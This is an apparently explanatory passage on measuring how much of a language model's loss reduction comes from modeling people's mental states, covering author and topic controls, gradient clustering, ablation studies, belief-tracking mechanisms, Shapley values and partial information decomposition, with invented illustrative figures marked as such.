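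The test also misses whatever the model infers about the author from the new text alone, because that text is present in both conditions. *Behavior Gated Language Models* (Shivakumar, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) shows that such information can matter. It adds a component that estimates blame, sadness and three other behaviors from the conversation so far. Perplexity fell from 66.32 to 64.71 on couples' therapy sessions (0.02 nats per token) and from 159.65 to 148.78 on conversations between cancer patients and their spouses (0.07 nats per token). The component had extra training on human ratings of behavior, which may explain part of the improvement. On newspaper text, it lowered the loss by 0.05 nats in a medium-sized network but by less than 0.01 in a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger network already used the same clues.

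Suppose a restaurant critic's new review contains the three words below. In her earlier reviews, she mentions that she lives in Leeds and complains about noise. The word "back" is from "I won't be back", which follows three complaints in the new review. The figures are invented. The last column shows how much modeling her opinions reduces the loss, whether the evidence for them is in the new review or the earlier ones.

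| Word | Gain from earlier reviews (nats) | Loss removed by modeling her opinions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 3.0 | 0 |
| loud | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| back | 0 | 2.0 |

Seeing her earlier reviews lowers the total loss on "Leeds" and "loud" by 3.8 nats, but modeling her opinions lowers it by only 0.8. For "loud" and "back", the earlier reviews lower the total loss by 0.8 nats, and modeling her opinions lowers it by 2.8. Without further controls, the gain from earlier reviews is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the contribution of mental-state modeling.

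### Controls for topic, style and opinion

An analyst can separate some of these causes by varying the author and topic of the texts the model gets. In every condition, these texts should come from the same platform and period, and they should be older than the text under test, since later ones may quote it. The losses below are invented and are for new posts about cycling. The first four sets of earlier texts have equal length, and the last two are shorter by the same amount.

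| Earlier texts | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.90 |
| Other people, other topics | 3.60 |
| Other people, cycling | 3.45 |
| Same person, other topics | 3.42 |
| Same person, cycling | 3.30 |
| Same person, cycling, some neutral sentences removed | 3.31 |
| Same person, cycling, stated opinions removed | 3.34 |

The total gain is 0.60 nats, but half of it comes from strangers' posts on other topics, which can only help the model identify the general kind of text. HaRT's results don't include this comparison with strangers' posts.

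**Another author on the same topic.** Posts about cycling by other people lower the loss by a further 0.15 nats, which measures how much the topic and its vocabulary help. Replacing them with cycling posts by the same person lowers it by another 0.15. This second drop includes the effects of the person's style, personal facts and opinions. It may miss some of the effect of opinions, because people who post about cycling probably share many of them. The analyst can check by comparing posts by authors who share the person's views with posts by authors who don't.

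*The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) comes close to this control. It reports the perplexity of 102 single-author research papers under a statistical model, given either the correct author or other authors. It also reports that a model using only authors predicted words clearly worse than models using topics. But the other authors were not a matched group writing on the same topic, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the author from that of the topic.

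**The same author on another topic.** In the table, these posts lower the loss by 0.18 nats compared with strangers' posts on other topics. This difference would reflect what stays the same when a person changes the subject, such as dialect, habitual phrases and general attitudes. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) tested whether perplexity could identify who was teaching a course, and included two courses by one instructor. The model confused courses on similar subjects more often, so topic mattered. It also confused the instructor's two courses more often than a simpler model did, which suggests it had learned something about the person. But the experiment measured identification errors and did not divide the loss between author and topic.

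Style needs its own control because it stays with the author across topics. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes a method that could provide one. A language model rewrites the new text in a neutral style. A second model then predicts the original wording from the neutral version, with another text and its neutral version as an example of style. The neutral version supplies most of the content, so any extra drop in loss from using an example by the same author instead of a stranger should come mainly from style. The method was designed to identify authors, so using it here would require comparing the losses directly.

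**Earlier texts without stated opinions.** This control removes the author's stated opinions from the earlier texts. None of these studies ran it, although it comes closest to measuring how much the author's beliefs contribute. In the table, removing opinions raises the loss by 0.04 nats, while removing the same amount of neutral text raises it by 0.01. That leaves 0.03 nats for the stated opinions, or 5 percent of the original gain. Annotators would have to mark the opinions first, and the author's word choice would still reveal some of them. A person who writes "anti-choice" instead of "pro-life" reveals a view on abortion even in a sentence that only reports an event. The analyst could replace such terms with neutral ones, then ask people to guess the author's views from the edited texts. If they still guess better than chance, the 0.03 nats leaves out some of what the earlier texts reveal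 about the author's beliefs.

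## Labels taken from the model's own computation

The tests so far change the text that a model gets and measure how the loss changes. An analyst with access to the model's parameters can also study how it computes each prediction. One way is to group tokens that the model seems to predict by the same means, then check whether any group involves minds. Another is to disable part of the model and see which predictions get worse.

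### Whether models learn separate skills

Grouping tokens this way makes most sense if a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that prediction draws on many discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model has either learned or not. On their account, some help far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Larger models, and models with more training, learn more of them.

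If each skill arrives all at once, it may seem odd that average loss falls smoothly as models grow. The explanation is that the average combines a great many small jumps. Suppose the k-th most useful skill helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it helps. For a model that has learned the first n skills,

average loss ≈ floor + c × n^−α

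where c is a constant. Doubling the number of skills then always removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. With an exponent of 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models, that fraction is about 6 percent. They also built an artificial task out of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, while the average loss declined smoothly.

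"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" borrows two terms from genetics to describe tokens. A token is monogenic if a single skill determines how well the model predicts it, and polygenic if several skills do. To distinguish the two, the paper tracks the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

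The token "drawer" in the story about Clara's letter would probably be polygenic, meaning that several learned skills lower its loss. Suppose its loss in four models of increasing size is 9.0, 4.0, 1.2 and 0.5 nats. The first drop might come from learning grammar, the second from learning to repeat earlier nouns, and the third from learning to track what Clara believes. Only the last drop, of 0.7 nats, would then come from modeling a mental state.

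Michaud and colleagues warn that their riskiest assumption is probably that learning is discrete. Language models typically improve gradually, and a smooth process might explain this more simply than many hidden jumps. Larger models might also learn different things from smaller ones, rather than the same things and more. The sharp drops could be noise, because the comparison used one training run for each model size. Improvement at several sizes is therefore evidence of several skills only if discrete skills exist.

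### Grouping tokens by gradient

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills automatically. Their method uses the gradient of a token's loss, which is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. If a model predicts two tokens with the same internal parts, their gradients should be similar. The method has five steps:

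1. **Choose the tokens.** They took 10,000 tokens from The Pile on which the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers, had a loss below 0.1 nats. They left out any token that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because the model could predict it by copying.
2. **Compute the gradients.** For each token, they computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters in the model's main layers.
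3. **Normalize them.** They divided each gradient by its length, so that only its direction mattered.
4. **Compare every pair.** They measured the angle between each pair of gradients and converted it to an angular similarity, which is 1 − angle/180°. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
5. **Form the groups.** They used spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as a network of links and divides it where the links are weak. They set the number of clusters to 400.

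In a model with only two parameters, three tokens might have gradients of (3, 4), (6, 8) and (4, −3). The first two both normalize to (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 1 even though the second is twice as long. The third normalizes to (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the others, so its similarity to each is 0.5.

Many of the clusters made sense, but not all. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. A more abstract cluster contained different numbers that continued a numerical sequence. The researchers also applied the method to a small model trained on simple children's stories. One of its clusters contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story, such as "wagon" after a boy gets his wagon back.

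That last cluster shows why the method could miss a mind-dependent token. "Drawer" also appears earlier in its story, so the method might group it with the repeated nouns even if the model used Clara's belief to choose it over "safe". The method puts each token in a single cluster, which effectively treats every token as monogenic, an assumption Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is probably unrealistic.

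Leaving out copied sequences causes a similar problem. In the story about David's wine, he first stores it "in the garage". The last sentence repeats those three words in "David thinks the wine is in the garage". If each word is one token, the filter would remove the second "garage" whether or not the model used David's belief to predict it.

### Low-loss tokens and the two totals

The clusters provide little information about remaining loss because the researchers selected only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the right token a probability above 90 percent. All 10,000 tokens together have less than 1,000 nats of loss, while on ordinary text, high-loss tokens contribute most of the average loss.

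The same tokens can account for a lot of removed loss. Suppose 100 of them form a cluster that depends on characters' beliefs, and a baseline predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 8 nats on each. The model's remaining loss on the cluster is less than 10 nats, so it has removed more than 790, though some of that reduction would still come from grammar and topic. The sample would also exclude a token whose loss falls from 5 nats to 3 because the model tracks a belief, even though that token has more remaining loss and more removed loss than a trivial one.

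A model with 19 million parameters probably has no cluster of tokens that depend on modeling a mind. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports that Pythia models performed at chance on false-belief passages at all sizes up to 12 billion parameters. An analyst would have to cluster gradients from a much stronger model, and the computation required grows quickly with model size. Even for the smallest Pythia model, comparing 10,000 tokens took a few hours on a high-end processor.

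Counting the tokens in each cluster would also give a poor estimate of how often text requires a skill. Michaud and colleagues tested the method on their artificial puzzles, whose true frequencies fall off with an exponent of 1.4, but the cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.1. That error would carry over into a share of loss based on cluster sizes.

### Splitting changes in loss by direction

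A method for polygenic tokens should let one token belong to several groups. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this by splitting the change in each token's loss during training into parts. Training moves a model's parameters a little at a time, and each move combines moves in many directions, just as walking northeast combines walking north and walking east. For one token and one direction,

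change in loss ≈ slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

Suppose a model moves 0.2 units in direction A and 0.1 units in direction B between two snapshots. If the loss on "drawer" has a slope of −2 in direction A and −3 in direction B, the moves lower the loss by 0.4 and 0.3 nats, or 0.7 in total. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for the curvature of the loss.

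The method chooses directions by going through snapshots of the model from different points in training. At each snapshot, it finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, among those at right angles to the ones already chosen. It then adds up the changes in each token's loss along each direction and groups tokens whose loss falls in a similar pattern at similar times. It groups tokens separately for each direction, so a token can belong to one group for its grammar and another for something else.

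The first test used a small network that adds three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When digits were grouped by their total loss during training, the groups largely matched the digits' positions, and at most 51 percent of any group involved carrying. Splitting the loss by direction showed that carrying was a separate skill whose effect the total loss had hidden, and 97 percent of the best group involved carrying.

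For English, they trained a network with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and analyzed 12,600 tokens. They found 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and a third contained similar phrases that don't rename it, such as items in a list. None of the groups they report concerned anyone's beliefs, goals or norms.

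This is weak evidence that no such group exists. Kangaslahti and colleagues based the labels on the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it, so words that depend on a character's belief would have received a label only if they shared a grammatical pattern. The researchers say the directions without simple labels probably contain other skills. Wikipedia articles also contain few characters who are mistaken about where something is, and a network this small may not track beliefs at all.

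The method is not well suited to attribution, because the parts an analyst would label do not add up to the loss that training removed. The 30 directions may cover only some of the movement in a space with 40 million dimensions. For each direction, the researchers also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average more than half of them. Discarding them is reasonable when looking for skills, but a share of loss has to include increases as well as decreases.

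A direction also isn't the same as a skill. When Kangaslahti and colleagues used random directions on the addition task, 90 percent of the best group still involved carrying. Carrying therefore affects the loss along many directions, and how much each one contributes depends on which directions the analyst chose.

### Whether belief tracking is a separate skill

Training snapshots can also show when a model learns to track beliefs and whether it learns to track facts first. *Developmental Trajectories* (June 2026) tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models at many points in training, using both the false-belief passages and the factual questions about the same stories. Performance on the false-belief passages depended on both model size and training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models on roughly 4 to 5 trillion. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved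 toward the end of their first stage of training.

In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accuracy on factual questions generally improved earlier and reached a higher level than accuracy on false-belief passages. We would expect this if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts, but it could also happen if a single skill handles both and the belief questions are harder. The study measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the two abilities use the same parameters.

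The model was poor at naming the character who first put the object away and tended to name the one who moved it later. It did better on what the first character believed, even though working out who is mistaken should in principle require knowing who put the object where. The study suggests that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one unified ability. If so, even the belief-related part of "drawer" would depend on more than one sensitivity.

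Part of the late improvement may come from a general preference for the old location rather than from better belief tracking. Near the end of the first stage, accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief passages without a verb like "thinks". At the same time, it fell suddenly on passages that had such a verb and a character who saw the move. The right answer is the old location in the first kind of passage and the new location in the second, so both changes are shifts toward the old location.

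An analyst who compares the loss on "drawer" before and after such a shift therefore needs both passages in which Clara saw the move and passages in which she missed it. If the loss on "drawer" falls where she missed the move but the loss on "safe" rises by as much where she saw it, the model hasn't become better at tracking beliefs. The analyst also needs tokens that depend only on facts, because a model improves at many things between two snapshots.

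### Ablation as a labeling test

Ablation tests more directly whether a prediction uses a particular part of a model. The analyst uses one set of stories to find a component that seems to track beliefs, then disables it and measures the loss on tokens in other stories. The measured tokens should include some that can be predicted using only facts from the same passage, because the component may also affect those predictions. The analyst also needs to disable a random part of the same size for comparison, because almost any damage can raise the loss a little.

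The figures below are invented increases in loss, in nats. "Safe" comes from a sentence that says where the letter is now.

| Disabled component | "drawer" (Clara's belief) | "safe" (a fact in the story) | "Scotland" (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General retrieval from context | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| Link between what Clara saw and what she believes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Random part of the same size | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

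Disabling general retrieval affects "drawer" more than any other intervention does, but it affects "safe" even more. An analyst who looked only at "drawer" would label it mind-dependent for the wrong reason. Disabling the link raises the loss on "drawer" by 0.85 nats more than on "safe", which is good evidence that the prediction uses Clara's belief.

### How models retrieve a character's belief

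Whether real models have such a separable link is an open question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It reports experiments on three open models with 14 billion to 405 billion parameters, using short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills the first container with beer and Carla fills the second with coffee, and the model has to answer what Carla believes hers contains.

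According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At the word for each drink, it stores the markers of the matching character and container. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their markers to find the marker of the right drink, which is "second". It then uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call this a lookback because the model stores information at an earlier word and retrieves it at a later word that depends on it.

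They tested the account by copying internal activity from the model's run on a second story, in which Carla came first and her drink was tea, into its run on the original story. In the 70-billion-parameter model, copying the activity at the last token from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Neither story had "beer" as its answer, but activity that meant "the first drink" would retrieve "beer" in the original story. Copying activity from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

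A model could use these same two steps for questions that don't involve beliefs, such as what a container holds, without considering what anyone thinks. Prakash and colleagues describe the lookback as fundamental to reasoning about text in general. They swapped activity between stories rather than disabling anything, but their account implies that disabling these steps would also damage the model's ability to retrieve ordinary facts.

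Another step is a better candidate for the link in the table. When a story states whether one character can observe another, the model forms a marker for that sentence and uses it to add what the observed character did to what the observer knows. Copying this information from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't changed the answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Disabling this step might affect predictions about beliefs more than predictions about facts. But these stories state who can see whom, while a reader has to infer from the train journey that Clara missed the move. The step could also be a general way to apply any stated relation between two people.

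### Whether disabling belief tracking damages retrieval

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) disabled parameters and damaged much more than the model's handling of beliefs. They used gradients to find the parameters that most affected the prediction of the last token in theory-of-mind stories, then excluded those that were also important for predicting general web text. This left at most 0.005 percent of the parameters in each part of the model. They replaced each remaining parameter with the average value of the other parameters in the same part.

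The table gives the average score on eight kinds of theory-of-mind task and the increase in loss on Wikipedia articles. The increase in loss is calculated from the perplexities that Wu and colleagues report.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Added loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.7 | 47.8 | 0.08 |
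| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6 | 42.9 | 0.01 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | −0.01 |

A change of 0.19 nats per token is large, although Wu and colleagues describe the changes in perplexity as marginal. It is about the size of the entire gap between Chinchilla's loss and its estimated floor, though the texts and tokenizers differ. An analyst who assumed that the disabled parameters are used only to model minds would attribute all 0.19 nats to mental-state modeling, even though few predictions in these articles can depend on it.

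Disabling the parameters also lowered theory-of-mind scores on stories that contain no false belief. In Qwen2 7B, accuracy on false beliefs about a container's contents rose from 50 to 52.5 percent. Accuracy fell from 87.5 to 52.5 percent when the character was told what was really inside, and from 75 to 40 percent when the container was open. The parameters seem to matter for following a story at all. If they were specific to false beliefs, we would expect accuracy to fall on the false-belief stories and hold steady on the others.

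Wu and colleagues also asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens, and most became much worse at it, especially with longer passages. Most models' scores on a broad multiple-choice exam fell too. The researchers attribute the damage to how these models track word positions. Jamba uses a different design, and its scores did not fall.

Stevens Institute of Technology announced this work's journal publication in August 2025. One of the researchers says in the announcement that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". A simpler reading is that a model can't retrieve what it needs from a story, whether a belief or a fact, if it loses track of word positions.

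The choice of parameters may also exaggerate the effect. For each model, Wu and colleagues tried many sizes of parameter set and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. Disabling random parameters had no effect, so it mattered which parameters were disabled. Showing that the effect was specific to modeling minds would also require disabling parameters chosen in the same way for a task like copying, then comparing the results.

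Some overlap between abilities may be harmless for labeling. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of models that respond to theory-of-mind tasks, and presents evidence that models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If so, disabling those parts should also raise the loss on tokens that depend on a hint or a joke. Those tokens should still be labeled mental because they depend on a speaker's intentions, though the analyst couldn't use the ablation to separate beliefs from goals. Overlap with copying could produce wrong labels, because copying doesn't require modeling a mind.

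Even when an ablation disables only belief tracking, the loss may not rise by the amount that belief tracking had lowered it. Setting a component's output to zero can give later layers values that they never received in training, so the model may predict "drawer" worse than a predictor that had no information about Clara. Replacing the output with its average over stories where Clara saw the move and stories where she missed it would reduce this problem. The rise can also be too small if another part of the model compensates for the disabled component. One check is to edit the passage as well. In the phone-call example, removing the evidence about Clara's belief raised the loss on "drawer" by 0.47 nats. If disabling the link raises it by 0.90, the ablation has probably done more than remove the information about her belief.

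## Dividing the loss on tokens with several causes

Even a perfect ablation of belief tracking would show only what belief tracking adds to a model that still has grammar, general knowledge and a tendency to repeat nouns. Predicting "drawer" depends on all of these. To compute a share of loss, an analyst has to decide how to divide the loss on a mixed token among its causes.

### Why one label per token fails

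The simplest rule labels each token with one cause and assigns all its loss to that cause. Suppose a model removes 100 nats of a baseline predictor's loss on a few pages of a novel. Tokens with no mental cause account for 60 of these nats, tokens with only a mental cause for 5, and mixed tokens for 35. The mental share is then 40 percent or 5 percent, depending on whether the tie-breaking rule counts mixed tokens as mental.

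Assigning each mixed token to its largest cause doesn't help much. The mental share is 5 percent if belief supplies 45 percent of the improvement on every mixed token, but 40 percent if belief supplies 55 percent. Dividing the improvement in proportion would give 21 and 24 percent in the same two cases.

Mixed tokens are probably too common to leave out, since Michaud and colleagues found signs that most tokens are polygenic. Annotators can divide points among the causes, but they can only guess at the proportions. It is better to base the division on measurements of the model's loss with each combination of causes available.

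### Overlap and joint need

Two causes overlap when either would be enough to predict the token, and they are jointly needed when neither helps without the other. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. If both contain the same message, the second adds nothing. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful alone.

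Beliefs can combine with facts in both ways. Suppose a story has a red box and a blue box and ends with "Clara opened the box on the left."

- **Overlap:** The letter is in the box on the left, and Clara thinks it is there. Either piece of information points to "left".
- **Joint need:** Clara thinks the letter is in the red box, and the red box is on the left. Her belief doesn't indicate a side, and the position of the red box doesn't indicate which box she will open.

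Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.45 when it can't tell which side she will choose and 0.90 when it can.

| Information available | Loss with overlap (nats) | Loss with joint need (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Belief only | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Fact only | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The belief and the fact together lower the loss by 0.69 nats in both stories. When they overlap, each lowers it by 0.69 nats alone, so adding their separate effects gives 1.39 nats, twice the real improvement. When both are needed, neither lowers the loss alone, so the sum is zero.

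Beliefs and facts probably overlap often in ordinary text, where most beliefs are true. False-belief stories are designed to reduce this overlap, so credit is easier to divide in them than in most writing.

The effects of context tokens don't simply add up in real language models either. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measured how far the combined effect of two context tokens on a prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. On average, the difference shrank as the two tokens got farther apart and as the predicted token got farther from them. The paper measured pairs of single tokens, but the evidence for a belief may be spread over several sentences.

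### Credit by order

One way to divide credit is to start with no causes, add them one at a time, and credit each with the resulting drop in loss. Let L be the model's loss with the listed causes available, B the belief, and E everything else the analyst is comparing with B.

first-in credit for B = L(neither) − L(B)

last-in credit for B = L(E) − L(B and E)

First-in credit measures how much the belief alone would improve the prediction, so it includes all of the overlap and none of the improvement that needs both causes. Last-in credit measures how much worse the prediction would get if the model lost only the belief, so it includes all of the improvement that needs both causes and none of the overlap. Statisticians have called the last-in measure a predictor's "usefulness" (Grömping, 2007, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*). In a linear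 model, the two measures are equal when predictors are uncorrelated but can differ a great deal when they are correlated.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they attribute cases of a disease to several risks. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study of chronic cough that attributed 41.2 percent of cases to smoking, and 51.2 percent to smoking and occupational dust together. If smoking is credited first, dust gets the remaining 10 percent. If each risk is credited as though it came first, the fractions can add up to more than 100 percent. One proposed solution averages each risk's credit over every possible order, which makes the fractions add up to the combined figure.

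This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Shapley (1967) describes it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. With two causes, it is the midpoint between first-in and last-in credit. Four causes have 24 possible orders, but the analyst needs only 16 losses, one for each combination of causes.

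*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies the Shapley value to a model's loss. The features' credits add up to the total improvement in loss, and a feature's credit over a whole dataset is the average of its credits on individual predictions. An analyst can therefore divide the improvement on each token separately and then average the results.

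The Shapley value assumes that every order of adding the causes deserves equal weight. In both stories about the boxes, it gives the belief and the fact 0.35 nats each, so it can't distinguish overlap from joint need. It also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose a repeated phrase in the overlap story would also be enough to predict "left". The belief's share then falls from a half to a third, because any one of three causes would be enough. Listing the fact and the repetition as one nonmental cause returns the belief's share to a half.

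A cause can also get credit without adding anything. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that Shapley values may credit features that a model doesn't use, because they are correlated with features that matter. Under Grömping's formula for two predictors, if only one has a direct effect and their correlation is 0.8, the other still gets 32 percent of the explained variance.

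Whether that is a mistake depends on how the causes are related. A critic's low opinion of a restaurant may produce both the negative tone of her review and the words "I won't be back". If the tone is only a by-product of her opinion, it arguably deserves no credit once we know the opinion. Clara's absence from the room also adds nothing once we know what she believes, but it deserves credit because it led to the belief. Grömping makes this argument about predictors in general and concludes that giving zero credit to a predictor with no direct effect isn't always reasonable. An analyst can't determine which case applies from the loss figures alone.

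### Unique, redundant and joint parts

Partial information decomposition measures overlap and joint need separately instead of dividing them between the causes. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. For two causes, it splits the improvement into four parts: what only the belief provides (U_B), what only the other cause provides (U_E), what either provides on its own (R, for redundant), and what only the two together provide (J, for joint, usually called synergy).

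improvement from B alone = U_B + R

improvement from E alone = U_E + R

improvement from both = U_B + U_E + R + J

The analyst can measure the left-hand sides, but they give only three equations for four unknowns. They determine J minus R, which is the improvement from both causes together minus the sum of their separate improvements, but not J or R individually. A difference of zero could mean no overlap and no joint need, or equal amounts of each. To find all four parts, the analyst also needs a rule that defines redundancy.

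These parts also show how the rules for dividing credit are related. The last two columns give the belief's credit in the stories about the boxes.

| Rule | What the belief gets | Overlap story (nats) | Joint-need story (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | Unique and redundant parts | 0.69 | 0 |
| Last-in | Unique and joint parts | 0 | 0.69 |
| Average over orders | Unique part, half the redundant part and half the joint part | 0.35 | 0.35 |
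| Decomposition | Unique part only | 0, with 0.69 redundant | 0, with 0.69 joint |

The simplest redundancy rule sets R equal to the smaller of the two separate improvements. It works for the boxes but can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose grammar lowers the loss on "drawer" by 1 nat because the next word must be a noun, and Clara's belief lowers it by 1 nat because it favors one place over another. Together they lower it by 2 nats, so each cause gets 1 nat of both first-in and last-in credit. But the rule gives 1 nat of redundancy, 1 nat of joint information and no unique information.

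Liardi and colleagues describe a similar fault in the measure that Williams and Beer proposed. If the target is a record of two independent coin flips and each source gives the result of one flip, the measure reports one bit of redundancy, although the sources share no information. Researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches without agreeing on one. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three desirable properties, each an extension of ordinary information theory, can't all hold at once. One of them is that no part is negative. The number of parts also grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four, so a full decomposition into syntax, topic, style and belief would be impractical.

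In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) applied the method to 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises. They measured how much the premises helped Llama 3.2 3B predict each claim. Under the smaller-of-two rule, an average of 0.63 bits per token was redundant, 0.32 was joint, 0.20 was unique to one premise and 0.19 to the other. When they replaced the premises with ones from other essays, redundancy fell to 0.12 bits per token.

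These figures add up to 1.34 bits. The first premise would get credit for 0.83 bits if it came first and 0.52 if it came last, or 62 and 39 percent of the total. Overlap outweighed joint information by more as premises were added, with a margin of 0.34 bits per token for two premises, 0.87 for three and 1.41 for four. If other kinds of evidence in text behave the same way, the order will matter more when a passage contains many clues.

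### A network with separate inputs for character and mental state

An experiment with simulated agents provides the losses needed for these calculations. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to predict how agents would move through small grid mazes. Each agent had learned to visit a particular square and then consume whichever of four objects it preferred. Some agents couldn't see the maze, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory.

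The full network has a character module, which processes four of the agent's earlier episodes, and a mental-state module, which processes the current episode so far. A third component combines their outputs with the current state of the maze to make predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained two versions with one module each and one with neither. They tested all four networks on 120 agents that were not in the training data.

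One of the network's predictions was which objects the agent would consume by the end of the episode. The loss for this prediction was the negative log of the probability the network assigned to each object's actual outcome, summed over the objects.

| Modules | Loss on test agents |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 |
| Character only | 0.16 |
| Mental state only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.14 |

Together, the two modules lower the loss by 0.22. The mental-state module lowers it by 0.06 (0.36 − 0.30) if we add it first, which is 27 percent of the improvement, and by 0.02 (0.16 − 0.14) if we add it last, which is 9 percent. Its average over the two orders is 0.04, or 18 percent. The character module's average is the remaining 0.18, or 82 percent.

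The same calculation for the other two predictions gives larger shares.

| Prediction | Total improvement | Mental state added first | Mental state added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects consumed | 0.22 | 0.06 (27%) | 0.02 (9%) | 0.04 (18%) |
| Next action | 0.39 | 0.14 (36%) | 0.13 (33%) | 0.135 (35%) |
| Future positions | 0.49 | 0.24 (49%) | 0.17 (35%) | 0.205 (42%) |

For the next action, the order hardly matters on test agents. But on the agents used in training, the mental-state module gets 74 percent of the improvement if it comes first and 29 percent if it comes last. For objects consumed, its credit on training agents is slightly larger when it comes last (0.03) than when it comes first (0.02). Differences this small may come from rounding. On test agents, its credit of 0.02 when it comes last could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03 before rounding, and each loss is a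 single figure with no margin of error.

Other rules give different answers for objects consumed. Grömping describes Feldman's weighted average over the orders in which predictors can be added, which gives no credit to a predictor that adds nothing when it comes last. With these weights, the mental-state module gets 11 percent. The smaller-of-two rule gives 0.06 redundant, 0.02 joint, 0.14 unique to character and nothing unique to mental state. But the same losses also fit 0.04 redundant, nothing joint, 0.16 unique to character and 0.02 unique to mental state.

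### Shuffling the input instead of removing it

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the full network after shuffling the mental-state module's output among agents, so that each prediction used another agent's values. The loss for predicting consumed objects rose from 0.14 to 0.23. This 0.09 rise is more than four times the 0.02 difference from leaving the module out, and would be 41 percent of the total improvement.

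Shuffling gives the network wrong information, so it is more like replacing Clara's belief than removing the evidence for it. The network without the mental-state module also learned in training to predict as well as it could from its other inputs, while the shuffled network had learned to rely on an input that shuffling then made misleading.

Shuffling the character module's output has a more extreme effect, raising the loss to 0.78, more than twice the loss of the network with neither module. This rise of 0.64 is almost three times the improvement being divided, so it can't be a share of that improvement. Ablating part of a language model can exaggerate that part's contribution in the same way.

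### Why ordinary text is harder to divide

Rabinowitz and colleagues knew what caused their agents' behavior because they had built the agents and set what each one preferred and how much it could see. They could also train a network without an agent's earlier episodes, because those episodes were a separate input.

Even so, the modules don't correspond exactly to character and mental state. When the researchers limited how much information the character module could pass on, some of its output represented the agent's type and some its preferred object. A preferred object is a goal, so if mental-state modeling includes goals, part of the character module's 82 percent belongs in the mental share. The current episode can also reveal the preference, since an agent that walks past three objects probably wants the fourth. The network with neither module can still learn how agents generally behave,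 so the 0.22 improvement excludes whatever that knowledge contributes.

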